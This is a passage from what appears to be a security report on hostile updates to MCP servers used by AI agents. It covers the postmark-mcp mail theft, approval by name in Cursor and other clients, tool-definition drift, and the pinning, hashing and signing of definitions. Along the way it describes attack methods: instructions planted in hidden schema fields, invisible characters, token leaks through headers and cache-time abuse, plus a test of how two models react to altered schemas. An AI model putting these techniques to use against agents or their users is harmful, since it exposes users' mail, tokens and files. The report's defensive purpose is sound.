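Controls on what a hostile server can reach have to sit outside it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tests hardened servers with built-in allowlists and guards on sensitive parameters. These can protect an honest server from a manipulated model, but the publisher of a hostile update can remove them.

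Isolation also doesn't stop a hostile server from acting through the model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that isolation controls access, not content, so false results and hidden instructions still reach the conversation. Limiting what the server can do this way requires restricting the other servers too, or keeping a server that handles sensitive data out of conversations with less trusted ones.

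### How these measures would have fared against postmark-mcp

Koi, which sells protection against such packages, guesses that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but the only measured number behind that guess is the download count. One organisation can download a package many times, so Koi's figure of 300 organisations could easily be several times too high. With 30 organisations, the same calculation gives 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

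Most of the usual measures would have done nothing about the theft:

| Measure | Effect on the stolen copies |
|---|---|
| Narrow token scope | None, because the server needed permission to send mail |
| Container or read-only files | None, because the theft used no files on the machine |
| Allowed network destinations | None, because the copies left through Postmark |
| Separate account | Partial, because only mail sent from that account leaked |
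| Approval of each call | None, because the server added the extra address afterwards |
| Rule on recipients | Would have stopped them, if applied after the server's code had run |

A network allowlist would have had to include Postmark's service, since the server sent mail through it. The server made a single, otherwise normal request to Postmark with an extra recipient, and Postmark delivered the copy. An allowlist would have been far more useful against the hostile release of dforge-mcp, which had to fetch its later stages from the attacker's infrastructure.

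The recipient rule has to be enforced at the email service, or at a gateway between the server and that service, where the blind copy is visible. If the client checks the arguments that the model wrote, it will find only the address the user wanted. A business that emails its customers can't list every legitimate recipient in advance, but it could refuse blind copies to any address outside its own domain. That would have blocked the copies to giftshop.club and inconvenienced most companies very little.

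## Why does a review made at installation expire?

A review covers the command, code and tool definitions as they were on the day of the review. The client usually stores much less, often only a name. Whether the review still applies a month later depends on how much has changed under that name and on what the client compares when it next starts the server.

### Approval by name

The code editor Cursor had the clearest failure of this kind. A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers for everyone who works on it, with a name, a command and the command's arguments for each server. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Cursor asked for approval when an entry first appeared, stored the answer under the entry's name, and never checked whether the command had changed after that.

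The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, built an attack that exploits this. They put an entry in a shared project with a harmless command that printed some text. Once the victim had approved it, they kept the name and swapped the command for one that opened a remote shell. Cursor then ran the new command without a prompt every time the victim opened the project. The attacker needs write access to the shared repository, which any colleague has, as does anyone who steals a colleague's account.

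Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even one added space, now triggers the prompt again. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the severity score as 7.2 out of 10. According to the security company Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before the researchers disclosed it.

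The fix ties approval to the entry's text, which stops this attack. But it doesn't detect a package that changes while the entry stays the same, so someone running postmark-mcp in the fixed version of Cursor would have seen no new prompt.

Other products also rely heavily on names. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a policy that lets a company restrict its developers to servers on an approved list. The policy checked the name and address of a remote server but only the name of a local one, so a developer could keep an approved name and change the command that started the server. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers. That closes the gap but limits the company to servers whose code it can't inspect.

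In VS Code, once the user trusts a project, the servers in its configuration can start without a separate prompt, so the editor's security guide advises users to read the server commands first. Anthropic's Claude Code is stricter at this stage. It keeps a project's servers pending until the user approves them, and in a folder the user hasn't yet trusted, it ignores approvals that came with the project's own files. Its settings still list the approved servers by name.

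### When a tool definition changes

An approved server can also send a different tool definition under the same tool name. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how eight MCP products respond to this as of 30 September 2026. Its test server had a tool named `read_file`. Partway through a session, the server dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a `webhookUrl` field for a web address chosen by the caller, but kept the tool's name and description the same. The server then announced that its tool list had changed, and the client fetched the list again and made a call that only the new definition allowed.

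Ameur and colleagues ran four of the products, read the source code of a fifth, and relied on documentation for the other three. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve the tool again. The table adds ChatGPT, which they did not survey, and leaves out the scanner mcp-scan.

| Product | What happens when an approved tool changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP kits for TypeScript and Python | They pass on the new definition without comparing it with the old one | Test and source code |
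| Vercel AI SDK | The same by default; an optional check reports that something changed | Test and source code |
| VS Code | Earlier approvals still apply, because they go by the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | It loads the new definition, and its permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop | Unknown | Documentation |
| Cursor | Unknown; its list of allowed tools goes by name | Documentation |
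| ChatGPT, company workspaces | It keeps the old definition until an administrator publishes the new one | Documentation |

The makers of the kits leave approval to whoever builds an application with them, so it isn't surprising that the kits give no warning. The VS Code and Claude Code results matter more to ordinary users, though they come from reading rather than from a test run. The scanner mcp-scan, used to check servers for tampering, stored a fingerprint of the description alone and gave no warning when only the input schema changed. Its developers removed even that check in version 0.4.6.

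Some clients keep a copy of the tool list, which can delay a change. A Cursor staff member wrote in the forum thread *MCP server regression* that the editor caches the list on purpose, and that a bug kept the old copy in place even after a user reconnected. As a workaround, the same reply recommends having the server send a change notice, which forces Cursor to read the list again. Whoever controls the server can therefore end the delay at any time. Claude Desktop refreshes its list automatically within a few hours, according to Zapier, a company that connects online services and runs an MCP server. New definitions therefore reach the model without any action by the user, whether or not the application displays a notice.

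ChatGPT's company workspaces come closest to making a review last. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that once an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT works from a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. To get the current version, an administrator presses a refresh button, which shows changes to existing tools beside the old text and leaves any new tools switched off. OpenAI does the same for plugins it offers to the public. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, asked why an edited tool description never appeared in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replied that a changed description must be resubmitted and reviewed again.

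The snapshot covers the tool list but not the server's code. An OpenAI staff member explained in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* that the tool list is fixed when a developer submits it, while every call still goes to the live server. The operator can therefore rewrite the code the same day. ChatGPT also doesn't tell administrators when a server no longer matches its snapshot. They are likely to find out when calls start to fail, but a competent attacker would keep the old calls working.

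### A census of the registry

This matters because many servers change after their first release. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often this happens across the whole official MCP Registry, using a snapshot from August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers in the snapshot, 8,900 had published more than one version. The snapshot contained 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025.

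For those 8,900, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with the next version's, and sorted the differences from these 37,160 comparisons into three kinds. An additive change adds something new and keeps the old. A breaking change removes a package or an address. A silent change alters the text or the destination behind an identifier but leaves every identifier the same.

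| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% is less alarming than it looks, because Kraishan counts any rewrite of a server's registry description as a silent change. A corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a change of purpose. About nine in ten of the servers in the 40.6% had a rewritten description.

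The 370 moved addresses come closer to a hostile update. The server keeps its name, but people who look it up reach a different machine, possibly with a different operator. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A client that saved the old address would presumably keep using it, so a move mostly affects new users and clients that consult the registry again. Very active publishers, one of whom released 1,159 versions, had little effect on the result. When Kraishan capped each server at 20 comparisons, the share changed by less than 0.05 percentage points.

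The servers that changed also did so early, with a median of zero days to the first change and one day between changed versions. Kraishan goes too far in inferring that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. Few people install a server on the day it first appears, and many of those quick second versions are probably publishers tidying a new listing. The census also mostly describes projects less than a year after they were first listed, and most are obscure, since the median server in the registry has one star on GitHub (a user's mark of approval).

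### What the census could not see

The registry has no field for tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. A publisher could rewrite the instructions for every tool without changing anything Kraishan compared. The census doesn't cover code either, so adding the line that copied mail to giftshop.club would have changed only the version number in the fields it compares. Kraishan therefore regards the drift figures as an underestimate.

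Ameur and colleagues sampled npm releases of official and popular third-party MCP servers. They installed each release with the dependencies that were current on its publication date, ran it, and requested its tool list. They obtained lists from 604 releases of 39 servers, which made 565 pairs of successive releases. Across these pairs, an existing tool's input schema changed in 1,197 cases, and only the tool's description or title changed in another 807.

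Many of these edits are trivial, so Ameur and colleagues looked for new or wider arguments that decide what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. They found at least 76 such changes among the 580 changes that left every old call valid. For example, Desktop Commander is a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the model choose the shell, the program that interprets the command, so a rule that allowed or forbade commands in one shell no longer determined what could run. Firecrawl, which collects web pages, added a field that lets the caller supply a web address.

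There is no sign that any of these changes was malicious. A name-based search flagged 84 such changes (some were later rejected and others added), all from six third-party servers, with 62 from two of those. The sample therefore can't give a rate for MCP servers in general. It does show that ordinary development of well-known servers widens what an approved tool can do. A client that doesn't ask for approval again would accept a hostile expansion in the same way.

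### Does drift predict weak security?

Kraishan also searched the GitHub source code of 14,353 of the servers for 31 text patterns that suggest a security weakness. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without, so if 10% of the stable servers had a finding, this ratio would imply that about 25% of the drifting ones did, not 30%.

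The ratio doesn't show that drift makes a server unsafe. The scan covers a single moment, and Kraishan favors the explanation that careless development produces both the churn and the weaknesses. Code size and age could also explain the ratio, which isn't adjusted for either. In a separate model, Kraishan found that larger and older projects had more findings, and those projects have also had more time to change their listings.

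A high-severity finding isn't a sign of malice either, since the most common kind by far was a server that accepts network connections without authentication. Kraishan labelled a sample of findings by hand and judged only 56% of them real. After correction, the share of servers with a high-severity weakness fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Drift may still be an easy way to choose which servers to examine more closely, but it would not have singled out a server like postmark-mcp, whose listing did not need to change. Popularity hardly helps, because the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

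The scan found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers, and Kraishan puts the upper bound at 0.027%. That bound is too low. The scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it fetched, so it had no definitions to examine for most servers. It looks for the blunt wording of published demonstrations and would miss a disguised instruction. It also read the code on GitHub, which may differ from the package that users install or the program that a remote operator runs. The result is decent evidence that crude poisoning was rare in public source code in August 2026, but it doesn't show much about whether trusted servers later acquire poisoned definitions, because Kraishan scanned the servers at only one point in time.

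### One release, fifteen sets of dependencies

A server's dependencies can change even when its publisher releases nothing and its user has specified an exact version. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found an example in the company's own laboratory. One server on an administrator's workstation, set to run one fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the libraries that handle encryption and login tokens and the MCP development kit.

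The cause was the launcher, uvx. The server's developers had supplied a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored it and used the package's looser list of requirements. As a result, each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions PyPI offered at the time. The assistant launched one server 162 times in a week, and most launches reused a stored copy, but the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

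Each rebuild is another chance to pick up a bad release. The hostile version of dforge-mcp was the latest one for under 36 minutes, and a machine that installs once is unlikely to hit a window that short. A machine that fetches some 60 packages from the registry every other day is much more likely to hit one, and the risk lasts as long as the server stays in use. The stakes on this workstation were high, because its servers reached 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

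Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installs the server or builds an image (a packaged copy of a program and its surroundings). Servers in the second group change less often, because a finished installation stays the same until someone repeats it. Lagermann also said that every administrator he had asked was using at least one server with the problem, but he didn't say how many he had asked, and people who talk to a security company about MCP aren't a random sample.

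Corelight did not report that any of the 15 sets was hostile, and most of the changes were presumably routine fixes. But a reviewer who read all 69 packages in the first week would have found different code by the fifth, even though the version number had not changed. Corelight stopped the drift on five servers by installing them once from lock files with hashes, but their packages will become outdated. Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 public servers or the sites that list them, and one vendor is now repackaging its server.

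### Who should prevent this?

In April 2026 a dispute broke out over how much of this burden should fall on users and developers. A local server starts when the client passes a command to the operating system, and the official MCP kits run whatever command they receive. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in the design. The security company's researchers had found it in GPT Researcher, a tool that let users add an MCP server by typing a command. When the researchers typed other commands, the machine hosting the tool ran them, even if no MCP server started.

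OX Security then ran commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained ten entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. It wants the official kits to accept only commands on an approved list, or to start servers only from a manifest that declares what will run. It argues that a single change to the kits would protect every product built on them. Its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper estimate from a company that sells protection against the problem, but the demonstrations don't depend on that figure.

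Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply that this isn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with local server connections, and says developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same weakness.

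ARMO, another security vendor, calls the research real but objects to the framing, because developers' machines have for years been full of files that start programs, such as editor tasks and npm installation scripts. This is a fair point about desktop software. OX Security itself reports that among the code editors it tested, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. Anthropic's answer is much weaker for a hosted service like GPT Researcher, where the person who types the command may be the attacker and the machine's owner never sees a prompt.

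Neither side's remedy does much against hostile updates. A list of approved commands would have to include npx and uvx, since most local servers start that way, and either one will fetch any package named in its arguments. OX Security's own catalogue includes a product whose command list attackers could bypass through npx arguments. A manifest would help only if it pinned the package's contents as well as its name.

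Explicit permission fails because a hostile update doesn't change the configuration file, so the user has no file change to approve or deny. Asking permission for each tool call could still prevent some of the damage, but most of the open-source clients and kits that Yao and colleagues traced don't do this by default. Server developers can't be relied on to ask for confirmation either. The same researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step of their own, and the developers of one server turned theirs off by default on the grounds that clients already ask.

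OX Security makes the stronger case that a fix would do most good in the official kits, though its own proposals wouldn't stop a hostile update. Cursor took less than two weeks to start asking for approval again when a configuration entry changes, and OpenAI already shows administrators what changed in a tool. If the official kits compared definitions by default, every application built on them would at least detect changes to an approved tool, and its developers would have to decide how to respond.

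## Does pinning a server stop a hostile update?

Pinning replaces a stored name with a record of exactly what the user approved, which is harder to change. The client or installer keeps this record and later refuses anything that differs from it or asks the user again. This stops a hostile update only if the update has to change what was pinned.

| What the pin fixes | What it stops | What still gets through |
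|---|---|---|
| Release number | New hostile releases of the server | Hostile releases of its dependencies |
| Every package in the dependency tree, by hash | Hostile releases of the server or anything it installs | Dormant code, and code the server downloads as it runs |
| Source commit | Packages that don't match the public source | Hostile code already in that commit |
| Tool definition | Changes to what the server tells the client about its tools | Changes to the code behind the tools |
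| Server identity | A different server inheriting an approval | Changes by the approved server's own operator |

### Pinning the code

A version pin names one exact release. Chi's *Pin your MCP server versions* gives the forms: `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` for npx, `==` and a number for uvx, and an `@sha256:` hash for a Docker image. Only the Docker form is "the entire fix", as Chi describes pinning, because an image's hash covers the libraries inside it. The npx and uvx forms pin only the server's own package, so its libraries can still change, as they did in Corelight's laboratory while the release number stayed the same. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would still have protected a user, since npm doesn't let a publisher put new contents under an old number.

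The AsyncAPI attack of July 2026 shows how a pinned program can still install a malicious dependency. *Coordinated AsyncAPI Supply Chain Attack* (Prabhu, 2026) reports that the attacker published a malicious version 6.11.2 of `@asyncapi/specs`, a library with 2.66 million downloads a week. The AsyncAPI parser, another library, depends on `^6.11.1`, a range that includes 6.11.2. Anyone who freshly installed a program built on the parser in the 2 hours and 48 minutes after the malicious version's release could have received it, even if they had pinned the program to an exact version.

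A lock file with hashes closes this gap if the launcher uses it, because the installer then rejects any package whose hash doesn't match. However, Prabhu warned that lock files made between 07:10 and 11:18 UTC on the day of the attack might still name the malicious versions, and advised developers to delete and regenerate them.

Users can also build a server themselves from a fixed source commit, as Docker does for its catalogue of MCP servers. This stops attacks that alter the package between the source and the registry. In the TanStack attack, the hostile code came from a poisoned build cache, so a build from the same commit on a clean machine would have left it out. Building from source wouldn't have helped with AsyncAPI, where the attacker committed the hostile code to the repository.

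None of these pins can lock a remote server's code to one version, because the user has no file to hash. A hash supplied by the operator wouldn't verify the code, because the operator could send the hash of an honest version while running another. Users of a remote server can pin its address and the tool definitions it sends.

### Pinning the tool definitions

A definition pin is a stored hash of an approved tool definition, which the client compares with what the server sends later. It works the same way for local and remote servers:

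1. **Collect.** The client sends `tools/list` and keeps each definition exactly as it arrived.
2. **Put in standard form.** Two programs can write the same record differently. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. A published standard, RFC 8785, settles such details so that equal records always produce equal text.
3. **Hash.** The client computes one hash per tool, so that a new tool doesn't disturb the pins on the others.
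4. **Store.** It saves the hash under the server's identity and the tool's name, with a copy of the definition, so that it can later show a reviewer what changed.
5. **Compare.** Each time it receives the list, the client repeats the first three steps. If a hash doesn't match, it withholds that tool until a person has approved the new version.

Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* sits between the client and the server, pins the server's configuration on first use, and requires manual approval of changes. According to its PyPI page, *mcpseal* hashes each tool's name, description and input schema, writes the hashes to a file that developers can keep with their project, like a lock file, and blocks calls when a definition changes. The choice of fields matters because a pinning tool can miss changes to fields it doesn't check, as mcp-scan did with input schemas.

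### How much of the definition to hash

The developer jkelly-dev1 tested this choice in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, but one whose tests run against real servers and the current revision of the protocol. The developer wrote eight hostile and three harmless changes to a set of five tools, then checked which changes each of 20 hashing policies would detect. The policies combine four choices of what to hash with five ways of putting it in standard form.

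The table shows 16 of the 20. The first number in each cell is how many of the eight hostile changes the policy caught, and the second is how many of the three harmless changes set off a false alarm.

| What goes into the hash | As received | Fields sorted | Fields sorted, internal references resolved | The same, with text cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Name and description | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
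| Every field the standard defines | 6 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 6 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| The whole object | 7 / 3 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |

A policy that cleans the text and then hashes only the name and description, which is the most an approval dialog typically shows, caught one in eight hostile changes and gave no false alarms. jkelly-dev1 considers this the worst combination because someone running the policy would notice nothing wrong.

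Hashing the whole object caught six more. Five were in fields that the reviewer never sees:

- a new input field for a web address, with a default that pointed to an outside collector;
- an annotation changed to mark a tool that sends replies as read-only;
- a title that made one tool look like another;
- an instruction planted in a field that the standard doesn't define;
- a marker named `x-mcp-header`, new in the current revision, which makes the client copy an argument into the header of the web request. Here the argument was an access token, and proxies along the way can read headers.

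The sixth attack added invisible characters to the description, so a person saw the text on screen in a different order from the one the model read. Cleaning the text before hashing deletes those characters, so the change goes undetected. Cleaning also removes the false alarm for altered spacing. Sorting the fields and resolving references did not cause any missed detections.

The header marker is the project's main example, but it seems less serious than the annotation. A hostile server already receives the token as an argument, so copying it into a header mainly helps someone who controls a proxy or can read its logs. A false read-only label can remove an approval prompt in VS Code, and a checker that hashes only the name, description and input schema, as mcpseal does, would miss it. A client that reads the definitions with the official Python kit can also miss the planted field, because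 the kit discards any field it doesn't recognise.

All 20 policies missed the eighth change. The tool's input schema referred to an online document that specified what the tool would accept, and the attacker edited that document. The definition itself stayed identical, so every hash matched. A better hash can't solve this, so the client has to either refuse definitions that refer to outside documents or fetch each document and pin it too.

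One developer chose all eleven changes, so the seven-out-of-eight result is not an estimate of how many real attacks a pin would catch. The ranking of the rows is more reliable, because a wider hash covers everything a narrower one does. False alarms would be much more common in practice than in this test. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues compared, changes to existing tools would have set off about three and a half alerts per update, though a few busy servers may account for many of them.

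### Do the hidden fields affect the model?

Pinning the description alone might be enough if models ignored the fields that reviewers don't see. jkelly-dev1 tested whether models ignore them in 120 calls, 60 each to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each of the five changes to hidden fields, each model received the same task six times with the original definition and six times with the changed one.

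Most of the changes had no measurable effect on either model. The misleading title didn't attract calls, and the planted instruction didn't lead the models to a different tool. One reason is that some fields may never reach the model. Anthropic's API accepts a name, a description and an input schema for each tool and rejects anything else, while OpenAI's accepts unknown fields without reporting what happens to them. The client's developer therefore decides whether to copy the remaining fields into the description.

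The models differed most on the change that added a field for a web address. Claude Opus 5 refused all six times. GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool all six times but never filled in the address, so the project's summary overstates the result when it describes this as executing an exfiltration-shaped change. Terra did send a ticket number, which the approved definition had no field for. The developer concludes that users can't rely on a model's own caution to protect them when a schema changes, and this disagreement between two leading models is enough to support that.

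The null results are much weaker evidence. With six trials, zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Each change was tested on one task. In the annotation test, Claude looked up the ticket first and never reached the decision the test was meant to measure. The 120 calls suggest that hidden fields mislead the person more than the model, but they are a poor reason to leave those fields out of the hash.

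### The server sets how often the client checks

A definition pin works only when the client fetches the tool list again, and since revision 2026-07-28 the server can influence when that happens. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires every tool list to include a `ttlMs` field, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. The client should use its stored copy until that time runs out. A change notice from the server ends the period early, but a hostile server can choose not to send one.

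McCaffrey (2026) proposed the field in April so that clients could keep up with changes without holding a connection open for notices. In the security section of the proposal, published by Model Context Protocol, McCaffrey acknowledges that a malicious server could set the field to a very long time, but calls the risk "minimal" because clients can ignore the hint or fetch the list again if they suspect a change.

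jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that behaves honestly until the client has approved it and then changes a definition. The client made twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, and the server declared its list fresh for five minutes.

| Client's rule | Lists fetched | Calls to the changed server before detection | Calls refused | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the server's time | 2 | 9 | 2 | 300 seconds |
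| Keep no list longer than a minute | 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Fetch the list before every call | 12 | 0 | 11 | 30 seconds |

If a client accepts the server's cache time, the server controls when the client notices the change. The server could ask for much longer than five minutes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit stores lists by default and caps the time at 24 hours. Developers can force a new fetch or switch storage off. The standard also lets a client keep using an expired list if a new request fails, so a server could extend the period by returning errors. The Python kit doesn't allow this.

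McCaffrey's conclusion is mostly right, but the reason given for it is weak, because a client with a stored copy has no sign that anything has changed. A better reason is that the model reads the same stored copy, so poisoned text can't reach it until the client fetches the new list, and the pin catches the change then. The delay does harm when an attacker changes the code and the definition together, because the altered definition is then the only visible sign and it arrives late. However, an attacker who can change the code could usually leave the definition alone and never set off the pin. Still, limiting the stored copy's lifetime to a minute or so on the client's side takes only one small request per refresh, and there is little reason to let the server choose the limit.

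### A copy under the same name

Each pin has to belong to a server, but MCP servers report their own names. According to Model Context Protocol, these names aren't guaranteed to be unique, and clients shouldn't rely on them to tell servers apart.

jkelly-dev1 showed what happens when a client does. A second server reported the first one's name and offered an identical copy of a tool that the user had approved. When the client filed its pins under the reported name, the copy passed as approved. No hash could have caught this, because every byte was correct. When the client filed them under the command that it used to start each server, the copy counted as new and needed approval of its own.

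In February 2026, malware installed a rogue server in several clients. If those clients had stored each pin under the name the server reported, and the rogue server had copied one the user had approved, it could have inherited that approval.

A remote server's web address is the equivalent of a local server's launch command. Either identifies a server better than its reported name, but neither identifies the code, so both can stay the same through a hostile update or a change of owner.

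### Signed definitions and published hashes

A pin stored by the client shows that something changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding that information with digital signatures. The provider signs each tool definition with a private key, and the definition includes a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature against the provider's public key, then compares the version and hash with the ones the user approved. If either has changed, the client asks the user to approve the tool again, even if the version number is the same.

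The three researchers also try to detect changes to the code behind the tool. The signed definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests a service accepts and the responses it returns. Changing the contract would change the hash and require a new approval.

But a contract describes the code's interface, and the code behind it can change. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool is approved to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider alters the server so that it also searches the Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The tool could do this while taking the same requests and giving the same answers, so its contract and hash could stay the same. ETDI would require a new approval only if the provider honestly declared the new access. Bhatt and colleagues offer demonstration code but no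 test of how many attacks the scheme catches. The scheme also requires providers to manage keys and clients to check them.

Sharif proposed a similar signing layer in March 2026, in an individual draft that was due to expire in September. Sharif acknowledges that a malicious operator can sign a poisoned definition and the signature will be valid.

A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would have every server publish a SHA-256 hash for each of its tools. SEP is the maintainers' label for proposed changes to the standard. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from the maker of a gateway for MCP traffic, describes the proposal as still open on 1 May 2026. The maintainers have not adopted it. Model Context Protocol's list of proposals published by late November includes the caching proposal as final but doesn't include SEP-1766.

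MCP Hangar decided to build the feature early. It requires an administrator to approve each new hash because the project considered it a security risk to accept the first one seen. The main benefit of a standard would be that all clients compute the hash the same way. Each client would still have to compute it from the definition it receives. If a client relied on the hash the server publishes, a hostile server could change the definition and keep sending the old hash.

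### Hostile packages with valid attestations

The malicious releases of AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp had valid provenance attestations, which are meant to show that a release came from the expected source. The malicious releases in two larger attacks earlier in 2026 had them too.

SLSA (2026), a project that grades how far users can trust provenance records, analysed the May attack on TanStack. The attacker published 84 malicious package files with attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. The attestations were accurate because TanStack's own release workflow had run with the attacker's code inside it. npm's built-in provenance meets the second of SLSA's build levels, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. The third level, which would have blocked this attack, also requires that one build can't poison another's cache or reach the signing keys. The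 third level doesn't protect against hostile code in the source itself.

In June an attacker compromised 32 Red Hat npm packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* counts 96 malicious versions, all with valid provenance. npm ties trusted publishing to a repository and a workflow's file name, but not to a branch. The attacker created short-lived branches and rewrote the workflow on each to publish a worm. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that protection on the main branch made no difference because the attacker never touched that branch.

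Some of the Red Hat packages were MCP servers. Orca Security's list includes three with MCP in their names, and Snyk's *@redhat-cloud-services/hcc-kessel-mcp* page describes one of them as a server for mapping service permissions, with three malicious versions out of seven. Few outsiders are likely to have run them. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that the packages were for building Red Hat's own web console and that no released product contained the malicious versions. It traces the attack to a GitHub account that a malicious VS Code extension had compromised.

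The attestations could still have helped someone who read them instead of only checking that they were valid:

| Attack | How the hostile code got in | Branch in the attestation | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Poisoned build cache | The main branch | An alert when a failed workflow run publishes a package |
| Red Hat, June | Rewritten workflow | A throwaway branch | A rule that releases must come from the main branch |
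| AsyncAPI, July | Commits pushed to the release branches | The usual release branches | Evidence that a second person had reviewed the commit |

No single check covers all three attacks. The TanStack workflow run failed its tests, but the attacker's code had already published the packages. SLSA estimates that monitoring for such releases would have caught them within minutes. The AsyncAPI commits were under the name "Your Name", the placeholder in an unconfigured git client. The September attack on dforge-mcp used the main branch, so it would have passed a rule about branches.

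Provenance is more useful against attackers who stay outside the project. Nobody could have produced a record linking the fake postmark-mcp package to Postmark's repository. The malicious MemOS plugin stood out because it lacked the source commit that earlier releases had. An installer would stop an attacker who has stolen only a publishing password if it refused releases with no attestation when earlier releases had one.

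### What "unchanged" and "built here" prove

A matching pin proves that the user has the same bytes that someone approved. If a tool's description contained a hidden instruction on the day of approval, the pin preserves it. A version pin on node-ipc 12.0.1 would have kept its dormant code in place without any warning. If the approved program is a loader, the pin doesn't cover what the loader downloads.

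A valid attestation proves that a particular workflow in a particular repository built the package. An owner who turns against the users, as phanpak did, can always pass that check by publishing through the project's normal process.

Pinning a local server removes most of the danger of a hostile update. If the whole dependency tree is fixed by hash, a new release can't reach the user until somebody moves the pin. Nearly all the attacks in the 2026 incidents depended on machines fetching a bad release within hours of its publication. The pin also holds back security fixes, so somebody has to move it eventually, and the protection then depends on what that person checks. The operator of a remote server, however, can replace the code an hour after the approval, and every pin the user holds will still match.

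## What can reviewing each update catch?

Moving a pin safely means checking the new version first. A new release, a new commit or a changed tool definition triggers a review, and the old version stays in use until a person or a program has read the difference. This is much less work than reading a whole server. Someone comparing postmark-mcp 1.0.15 with 1.0.16 would have found one added line, which copied a stranger on every message, and a mail tool has no innocent reason to do that.

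### What to compare

The code is the obvious thing to compare, but some of the known attacks left clearer signs elsewhere.

| Part to compare | What the comparison could have shown |
|---|---|
| Code | The blind copy in postmark-mcp |
| Full dependency list, including indirect ones | node-ipc moving to a new version after 21 months without a release |
| Tool definitions | Desktop Commander's new argument for choosing the shell |
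| Requested permissions | Nothing for postmark-mcp, which already had permission to send mail |
| Network addresses in the code | giftshop.club, or the outside address that mcp-search-server began to contact |
| Release workflow | The three edited lines that let any push to dforge-mcp's main branch start a release |
| Published package against its claimed source | Code in the TanStack packages that was missing from the repository |

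Reviewing only source files can miss changes in an update. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (2023) found that a significant share of npm packages publish bug-fix releases that change no JavaScript or TypeScript files and no dependencies. These releases must change something else, so the researchers recommend that review tools also handle configuration files, shell scripts and embedded binaries.

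Users run the package from the registry, which may differ from the source on GitHub, so reading the changes on GitHub is not enough. To compare the two, the reviewer has to build the package from the source and check the result against the published one. Like installing from a fixed commit, this protects against code added during the build, but not against hostile code in the repository itself.

A reviewer can also compare what each version can do. npm packages have major, minor and patch releases, and a patch release should only fix faults. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) examined past updates to the 1,000 npm packages that most others depend on and found that 85.3% of patch updates and 59.8% of minor ones needed no new capabilities, such as access to another of the system's built-in modules. A patch release that needs a new capability therefore deserves a closer look, particularly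 since attackers often choose patch releases, which many projects install automatically. But postmark-mcp 1.0.16 was a patch release that needed no new capabilities, so a reviewer who read only updates that added capabilities would have let it through.

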